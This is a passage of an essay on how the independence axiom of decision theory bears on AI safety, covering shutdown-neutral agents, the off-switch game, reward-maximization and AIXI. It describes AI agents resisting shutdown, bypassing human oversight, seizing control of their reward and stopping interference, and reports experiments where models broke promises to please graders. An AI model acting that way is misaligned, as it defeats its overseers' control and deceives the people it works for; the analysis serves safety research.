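In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down could convince an AI that continuing would be harmful, or the AI might simply care about respecting the request. An AI that cared about respecting the request would violate the condition that the agent doesn't care about attempted manipulation. The objection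 is reasonable, but Thornley argues that an aversion to manipulating the shutdown button might not cover every method of manipulation or be strong enough to outweigh a large gain. Neither argument depends on independence.

### Comparing only trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping completeness by giving agents Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent can have preferences between trajectories in which it shuts down at the same time, but it has a preferential gap between any two in which it shuts down at different times.

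For example, suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of making one paperclip before an early shutdown and a 10% chance of making three before a later one. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of making none before an early shutdown and a 90% chance of making two before a later one. Resisting gives more paperclips on average, 1.8 instead of 1.2. But allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so Thornley's agent allows it.

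This conclusion needs a condition about lotteries, which Thornley illustrates with free ice cream. If a wheel decides your flavour and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the vendor to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between different lengths won't give anything up to make one more likely.

The condition contains a restricted form of independence. If the agent prefers A to B and has no preference between A and C, it must also prefer pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)C. The argument needs this only when A and C have different lengths, so the agent could still use the p² rule to compare lotteries of the same length.

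The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at one or more trajectory lengths and better off at none. Thornley expects this to be true almost always, because an agent that spends time and computing power on resistance can't spend them on its goals. One exception is an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button, but people could guard against such accidents by installing several buttons.

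### From separate lengths to expected utility

Refusing to pay for a later shutdown is not enough to make the agent useful. Suppose it can earn either $1 today and nothing tomorrow, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow, with a 1% chance of being shut down in between. The first option is better if the agent is shut down before tomorrow and the second is better if it isn't, so the refusal doesn't determine which option it should choose.

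To fill this gap, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when it compares lotteries of any single length. The agent then has a separate utility function for each length. Developers can put these functions on a common scale by training the agent to be indifferent between gaining a dollar in a short life and gaining a dollar in a long one, when the two lives are equally likely.

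The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose X gives a utility of 5 if the agent's life is short and 1 if it is long, while Y gives 2 if it is short and 3 if it is long.

1. Let A give 4.5 and 1, with each length equally likely. X is better than A at the short length and equal at the long one, so the agent prefers X to A.
2. Let A\* move 2.25 units of A's utility from the short length to the long one, giving 2.25 and 3.25. Because of the common scale, the agent is indifferent between A and A\*.
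3. A\* is better than Y at both lengths, so the agent prefers A\* to Y.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y.

The probabilities that X and Y assign to each length don't affect the result. The agent adds up each lottery's utilities for the different lengths, which gives 6 for X and 5 for Y, so it picks X. When there are more than two lengths, the second step also needs a weak version of independence. This version requires that if two lotteries have the same probabilities of each length, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent after the same third lottery is mixed into both.

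Thornley describes the result as maximizing expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over lengths. In the earlier example, the agent now waits for the $3, because that option totals 3 and the other totals 2.

The proof uses independence within each length, but an agent can be useful without satisfying independence. An agent that scored each length by the p² rule and added up the scores would also wait for the $3 and still refuse to pay for a later shutdown. The agent does need a complete ranking of the lotteries it faces.

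### The proposal's own violation of independence

Thornley's agent satisfies independence when all the possible lives are the same length, but violates it overall. Suppose X gives an 80% chance of a short life with one paperclip and a 20% chance of a long life with six. Y gives a 20% chance of a short life with one paperclip and an 80% chance of a long life with five. The agent prefers X because it is as good as Y if the life is short and better if the life is long.

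We now mix each lottery equally with Z, which gives a long life with one paperclip for certain. The average in a long life is then about 1.8 paperclips for the mixture with X and 2.8 for the mixture with Y. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y, which violates independence.

This violation could undermine the proposal. Suppose a money-making agent is about to see a coin toss. If the result is good, the agent can earn an extra $3, but it has an 80% chance of shutting down first. If the result is bad, it will have a long life but earn nothing extra. Before the toss, the agent would build a robot to resist shutdown after a good result, if the robot were free, because this would raise the agent's average earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 without changing its earnings in a short one.

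Thornley replies that binding itself in this way will usually cost the agent something. If the robot costs $1, the agent won't build it. Once the agent has seen the result, it won't pay anything to resist shutdown.

That last point assumes that the agent decides afresh after the toss. A resolute agent could adopt a policy of resisting after a good result. If resistance costs 10 cents, this policy scores about 5.19, compared with 4.5 for never resisting, so the agent adopts it and later resists. Resolute choice protects agents from money pumps when they violate independence, but here it would make the agent less safe.

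Thornley also considers whether the threat of money pumps might lead the agent to change its preferences. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and resource-intensive, and thinks that an agent that doesn't care when it shuts down would make them in the way that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

A different weakness is that Thornley's agent is reckless. It would rather steal $2 than earn $1, even if stealing gives it a 99% chance of shutting down before it can earn another $100. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because not paying leaves you richer whether or not you end up in jail. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

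### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin shrinks if the agent keeps choosing to run for the same length of time over a series of attempts, and the agent can't remember its earlier choices. The best strategy is therefore to choose at random how long to run and collect as many coins as possible in that time.

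The researchers used 976 grids for training and 200 for testing, and no test grid was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. They also trained a language model on multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Grid agent trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

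Usefulness is the value of the coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected at the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 62–38 split about 0.96 and a 79–21 split about 0.75. The grid agents scored higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, which are both standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The language model matched its counterpart trained with an ordinary reward.

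This definition of usefulness doesn't count what an agent loses by not trying to live longer. In one grid, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent averages 3 and an agent that always delays gets 4, yet both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad regards this as a large loss of performance to accept for safety.

The agents chose between trajectories, not lotteries, so the experiments don't test the conditions that lead to expected utility. Random choice is also ambiguous evidence of a preferential gap, because an agent that violates independence might randomize when it strictly prefers a mixture of the options.

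### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the agent a reason to want human oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that isn't sure whether an action would help or harm a person. The action has value U to the person, and the robot wants what the person wants. The robot can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or defer to the person, who can let it act or switch it off.

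If the person stops exactly the harmful actions, deferring always yields the larger of U and 0, so it is never worse than acting or switching off. Stochastic dominance is therefore enough to favour it. If the action might be either helpful or harmful, the p² agent strictly prefers to defer, while a maximin agent is indifferent between deferring and switching itself off because the worst outcome of each is 0.

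If the person can make mistakes, the robot has to compare lotteries. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −9, and the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then gives a 64% chance of 10, a 32% chance of 0 and a 4% chance of −9.

| Rule | Act | Defer | Switch off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
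| Expected utility | 6.2 | 6.04 | 0 | Act |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 3.16 | 3.39 | 0 | Defer |
| Maximin | −9 | −9 | 0 | Switch off |

The expected utility maximizer bypasses the person because it would lose more from the person stopping helpful actions than gain from the person stopping harmful ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the general point that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain about what the person wants and knows the person is irrational.

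The p² agent is sometimes less deferential than the expected utility maximizer. Suppose the action has a 20% chance of being worth 10 and an 80% chance of being worth −10, and the person errs 10% of the time. Deferring has an expected utility of 1, so an expected utility maximizer defers. The p² agent values deferring at about −1.2 and switches itself off, which is safe but not very useful.

How we judge a design also depends on the rule we use to evaluate lotteries. *Human Control* (2023) counts an agent as solving a shutdown problem if the human's expected utility is not negative. In the table's example, acting without permission would pass that test, but both acting and deferring would fail a test based on the worst case.

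*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a similar game. Non-Archimedean utilities can make one consideration outweigh any amount of another, which violates continuity but can satisfy independence.

### Utility indifference

Utility indifference is meant to stop the agent from caring whether someone presses the shutdown button, by compensating it for shutdown. The agent has one utility function for normal operation and another for after someone presses the button. *Utility Indifference* describes a version that adds a correction to the second function, equal to the highest expected utility available in normal operation minus the highest available after the button is pressed. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button.

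According to the page, researchers now consider this version flawed. Thornley criticizes a related design by Stuart Armstrong because its agent behaves as if shutdown were certain not to happen, and so has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working.

The method also depends on independence. Suppose normal operation gives the agent an even chance of 4 or 0, and shutdown without compensation is worth 0. The correction is 2, which makes an expected utility maximizer indifferent between shutdown and normal operation. The p² agent values normal operation at 1, so it would want someone to press the button.

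We could reduce the correction to 1, so the p² agent is indifferent between certain shutdown and certain normal operation. But it would value an even chance of each at only 0.75. It would therefore give up almost 0.25 in utility to make sure someone pressed the button, or to make sure nobody did.

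## Does calling an AI a reward maximizer assume independence?

The arguments about shutdown assume an agent that already has preferences. Real AI systems get whatever preferences they have from training. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's behaviour and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it scores higher. The score is the reward, and people often call the resulting system a reward maximizer. They may mean that a reward can express any goal, that training produces a system that wants reward, or that such a system would seize control of its own reward. Independence matters to each claim in a different way.

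### Writing goals as rewards

In 2004 the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected value of a sum of rewards, where each reward is a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows which preferences fit this description. In the paper, an outcome is a finite history of everything the agent observes and does.

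The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are nearly enough. They give each history h a utility u(h), and if we set the empty history at 0, we can define the reward for a further step t as the utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The rewards along a history add up to its utility, so maximizing expected total reward is the same as maximizing expected utility. But the reward for a step can depend on everything before it, so whoever assigns the rewards has to remember the whole history.

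Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. To get these, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. If the factor is always 1, for example, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories begins with an extra chore. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r gives

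u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its histories.

| Condition | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Completeness and transitivity | A ranking of all lotteries over histories |
| Continuity | A single number for each history |
| Independence | Averaging over chance |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Rewards that add up over time and ignore earlier steps |

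When outcomes don't involve chance, the hypothesis doesn't need independence, because the formula for r(t; h) turns any ordinal utility function over histories into a reward. When they do, the expected total reward is linear in the probabilities of histories, so no reward can reproduce the risk-weighted agent's ranking of all lotteries, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

A reward can still reproduce that agent's behaviour in a single problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a task is a single policy with a fixed action for each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. The reward could give a point for each prescribed action, like the twitching robot's utility function. In the two-stage Allais tree, it would give the agent a point for taking the million, which is what the resolute p² agent does.

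### What Markov rewards leave out

Many reasonable goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, often for reasons other than independence. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. In a simpler case, an agent has two states and two actions, and should take a different action in each state. A Markov reward that made both acceptable policies optimal would make both actions optimal in both states, so the policies that take the same action in both states would be optimal too.

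Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share of expressible sets fell as the policies within a set differed more from each other.

Risk aversion can cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate consider someone who prefers a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. One way to get this preference is to maximize the expected square root of total reward, which gives about 2.24 for the sure reward and 1.66 for the gamble. But an agent that has already collected 100 would take the gamble, because the gamble then gives about 10.27 and the sure reward about 10.25. The right choice depends on the running total, which is not an input to a Markov reward.

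Skalse and Abate prove that this limit is general. If the discount rate is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, one reward's totals are a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. So no Markov reward can represent the square root of another reward's total. The agent in the example still obeys independence, because it maximizes expected utility.

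*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives, and cites the Allais paradox. The warning is too broad, because independence rules out risk-weighted utility but allows any degree of risk aversion that comes from the shape of a utility function.

Other goals do violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when a goal limits an average. Suppose an autonomous taxi should earn as much as possible while using at most 1 unit of energy per trip on average. A slow route earns 1 and uses 1 unit, and a fast route earns 3 and uses 2. Only the slow route meets the limit, so it ranks higher. Mixing each route equally with staying parked reverses the ranking, because the fast mixture uses an average of 1 unit, which meets the limit, and earns 1.5 on average, while the slow mixture earns 0.5.

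| Goal | Condition it violates | Would a reward with memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| Always move in the same direction | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it records the first move |
| Maximize the expected square root of total reward | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if it records the running total |
| Maximize earnings within an average energy limit | Independence and continuity | No |
| Maximize the lower of two average rewards | Independence | No |
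| Maximize average safety, using average speed only to break ties | Continuity | No |

Suppose one action benefits only the first objective and the other benefits only the second. An agent that wants to raise the lower of the two average rewards then strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing either action outright, like the parent with one car.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that wants a high average reward with little variance. It receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so the total is always 1. They attribute the lack of a Markov reward for this goal to their fifth axiom, and fix the problem by letting the reward depend on earlier steps.

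This fix gives the right policy in the example, but it can't reproduce the agent's whole ranking. Suppose the agent's score is the mean minus three times the variance. A sure 1 scores 1 and a sure 0 scores 0. If each is mixed equally with a sure 0, the first scores −0.25 and the second still scores 0. The preference has reversed, so the agent violates independence no matter how much of the history the reward depends on.

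Some goals concern what an agent could have done. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An ordinary history doesn't record whether return was possible, because two environments can produce the same history when only one of them allows return. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express such a goal in any one known environment, but usually not in all environments at once.

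### The training objective

In standard reinforcement learning, developers look for a policy π with a high value of

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ, P(τ | π) is the probability that the policy produces τ, and R(τ) is the total reward for τ. If a developer picks one of two policies at random at the start of each episode, the mixture's J is the weighted average of theirs. With trajectories as outcomes, this way of ranking policies satisfies independence by construction, whatever the rewards are.

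Some popular training methods depart from this formula. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) examines training on questions with right and wrong answers. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, maximizes p, the chance of a correct answer, averaged over the questions. GRPO, a method for training models to reason, comes close to maximizing the average of arcsin(√p). It samples a group of answers to each question and divides the differences in their rewards by the group's standard deviation. That standard deviation is small when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so raising p counts for more near 0 or 1 than in between.

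The table compares two policies on two questions, then mixes each policy equally with one that always fails.

| Policy | Success on question 1 | Success on question 2 | Average success | Average arcsin(√p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 50% | 75% | 1.178 |
| Y | 98% | 55% | 76.5% | 1.132 |
| X half the time, otherwise fail | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 0.654 |
| Y half the time, otherwise fail | 49% | 27.5% | 38.25% | 0.664 |

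REINFORCE ranks Y above X both before and after the mixing. The GRPO formula ranks X above Y before the mixing and Y above X after it, which violates independence.

The standard GRPO objective, as given in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the reference model gives each half the time. A model that always gives the same answer incurs a penalty, but one that chooses between the two with equal probability doesn't, so the objective ranks this mixture strictly above either answer alone.

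### Scoring the best of two attempts

Developers may also want at least one good answer from several attempts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a method for training on the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a more stable way to train on the best of k graded scores.

Suppose a model faces one of two equally likely problems and gets two attempts. Strategy A solves only the first problem, and strategy B solves only the second.

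| How the model picks its strategies | Chance that a given attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B both times | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One coin toss, then the same strategy twice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A new coin toss for each attempt | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A first, then B | 0.5 | 1 |

If the model tosses a new coin for each attempt, it fails only if it picks the wrong strategy both times, which has probability 1/4. If an outcome is a single attempt, this objective violates independence, because it ranks an even mixture of A and B above either one alone.

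The violation disappears if we define an outcome as a pair of attempts. The objective is then the average of a number that is 1 if either attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it is linear in the probabilities of pairs. A mixture of "A twice" and "B twice" scores 0.5, as independence requires. The best plan is to try A and then B, which involves no randomness. The model randomizes only because it can't coordinate its independent attempts.

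Risk-weighted utility has a similar interpretation. If one attempt at a task with graded scores has probability p of reaching a given score, then at least one of two independent attempts reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The average of the better of two attempts is therefore a risk-weighted utility with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². Both attempts reach the score with probability p², so the p² agent values a lottery at the average of the worse of two independent draws. Developers could train for the p² rule by scoring the worse of two attempts, and they would still be maximizing an expected value over pairs of attempts.

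### Does the trained model want reward?

These formulas all describe how developers score a model, which may differ from what the model pursues. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), a "reward optimizer" is an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents.

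Turner describes reward as a "cognition-updater" because it strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The robot was probably processing information about trash at the time, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice and collect trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing the button might even make the robot care less about trash, which would be a reason not to press it.

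Turner rejects the argument that an AI will pursue reward because training selects for high reward. The same argument would imply that animals pursue genetic fitness, since evolution selected for it, but they don't. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the end of the level in the CoinRun example.

Turner limits the argument to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as REINFORCE, and says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways the essay doesn't analyze. Pretraining includes a lot of text about reward, so the model may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms.

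Even a model that wants reward might not maximize expected reward. Training penalizes a rule for choosing between lotteries only if the rule lowers average reward in the training episodes. If the best action in every episode stochastically dominates the others, a p² agent that wants reward does as well as an expected reward maximizer. Training on the Allais choices, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, would push a model toward L2 and L4. That training might not change how the model chooses between lotteries over anything else.

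### Evidence that models pursue their score

Recent experiments give some support to the view that models can learn to care about their score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader, the program that scores it, will reward. The tests used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

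The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents reverse the two. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

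| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

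To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They also compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on its tests. The original shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they caution that cheating alone doesn't prove that a model cares about reward, because the model might skip difficult tests out of habit.

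Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from other developers' models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these, neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

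These results weaken Turner's case, at least for language models, but they don't show that the models want reward for its own sake. A model might instead please the grader to avoid changes to its other goals, and the method can't distinguish the two motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possibilities, such as a model that wants developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets.

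The experiments also don't test independence. If a model wants a high score and believes that breaking a promise makes a high score more likely, then breaking the promise is better by stochastic dominance, other things equal.

### Seizing control of the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that does plan to get as much reward as possible. In its example, a box displays a number that shows how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

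1. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: reward depends on the number on the box, or on whatever number the camera sees.
2. The agent can test them by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera.
3. If its reward rises, the agent learns that it needs to control what the camera sees.
4. It then gets the most reward by keeping that control for as long as possible and stopping anyone who might interfere.

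The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports their conclusion that the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. The argument relies on six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
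- It has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended.
- The test is cheap, whichever hypothesis is true.
- If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
- An advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents in any contest that it can win.

None of these assumptions involves independence. If controlling the reward raises the chance of getting a total reward of at least x, for every x up to the maximum, it stochastically dominates leaving the reward alone, and the p² agent will seize control just as an expected reward maximizer will. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) makes a similar argument about agents that maximize expected reward. It describes an agent that has already neutralized every threat and can give itself the maximum reward. As with absolute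 power in Tarsney's model, this result doesn't depend on taking an average.

If the attempt might fail, the choice can depend on the rule for comparing lotteries, as it did for the takeover gamble discussed earlier. The exception is again when only two results are possible, here full reward or none, because stochastic dominance then settles the choice.

The rule also affects whether the agent runs the test. Suppose doing its job earns a total reward of 6, and controlling the camera earns 10 if reward depends on what the camera shows and nothing otherwise. Running a conclusive test reduces the total by 0.1. An agent that runs it gets 9.9 if reward depends on the camera and 5.9 if it depends on the box.

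| Rule | How likely the camera hypothesis must be before the agent runs the test |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | above 2.5% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | above about 16% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = √p | above about 0.06% |
| Maximin | never runs it while in doubt |

A built-in bias that stops the p² agent from experimenting might therefore not stop an expected reward maximizer. Cohen and colleagues discuss risk aversion, imitation learning and other possible remedies, but have concerns about all of them. The p² agent's kind of risk aversion gives little protection if the penalty for testing is small enough. With a penalty of 0.001, the agent runs the test if it thinks the camera hypothesis is more than about 1.6% likely. With no penalty, it runs the test if it thinks the hypothesis has any chance of being true.

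Changing the agent's objective may work better. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies designs that remove the incentive to tamper. In one, the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function. By that standard, rewriting the function gains nothing in itself, whichever rule the agent uses to compare lotteries.

### AIXI

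AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It calculates each policy's expected total reward across every computable environment, giving exponentially more weight to simpler ones, and picks the policy with the highest. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. Turner accepts that AIXI is a reward maximizer but doubts that real training would produce anything like it.

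AIXI takes an average both over chance events within each environment and over its uncertainty about which environment it is in. If w is the weight of an environment ν, a policy's value is

V(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π in ν).

This formula is linear in the weights, which it treats like the probabilities of a lottery, so a policy that is best at the start stays best as observations come in, except after histories to which AIXI assigned zero probability. A version of AIXI that used the p² rule would lose this guarantee but still seize its reward if it could do so safely.

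*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a related measure of intelligence, the expected total reward an agent would earn across all computable environments. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but its score is not evidence that the most intelligent agents obey independence, because defining the measure this way already assumes that averaging is the right way to combine results.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. The resulting agent doesn't need rewards, but it still maximizes expected utility, so it obeys independence. Its utility still depends on what it observes and does, so it could have a reason to control its own observations.

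Wyeth and Hutter also examine a problem with AIXI's beliefs, which is that some of its hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. This could mean that the agent dies at that point, or that it has no idea what happens next, in which case it could assume the worst. They calculate this pessimistic value with the Choquet integral, which takes the lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

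Their example has two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The agent discounts later rewards so that receiving 1 at every step is worth 1 in total.

| Policy | If missing predictions mean death | If the agent assumes the worst possible rewards |
|---|---|---|
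| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Assuming the worst makes action 2 more attractive here, because the lowest possible reward is 1 and death gives no reward. The pessimistic value is the lowest value over a set of distributions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, when utilities are never negative, it is also an ordinary expected utility if unfinished histories count as outcomes and each is worth as much as its worst continuation. The best action therefore differs between the two columns, even though both are consistent with independence.
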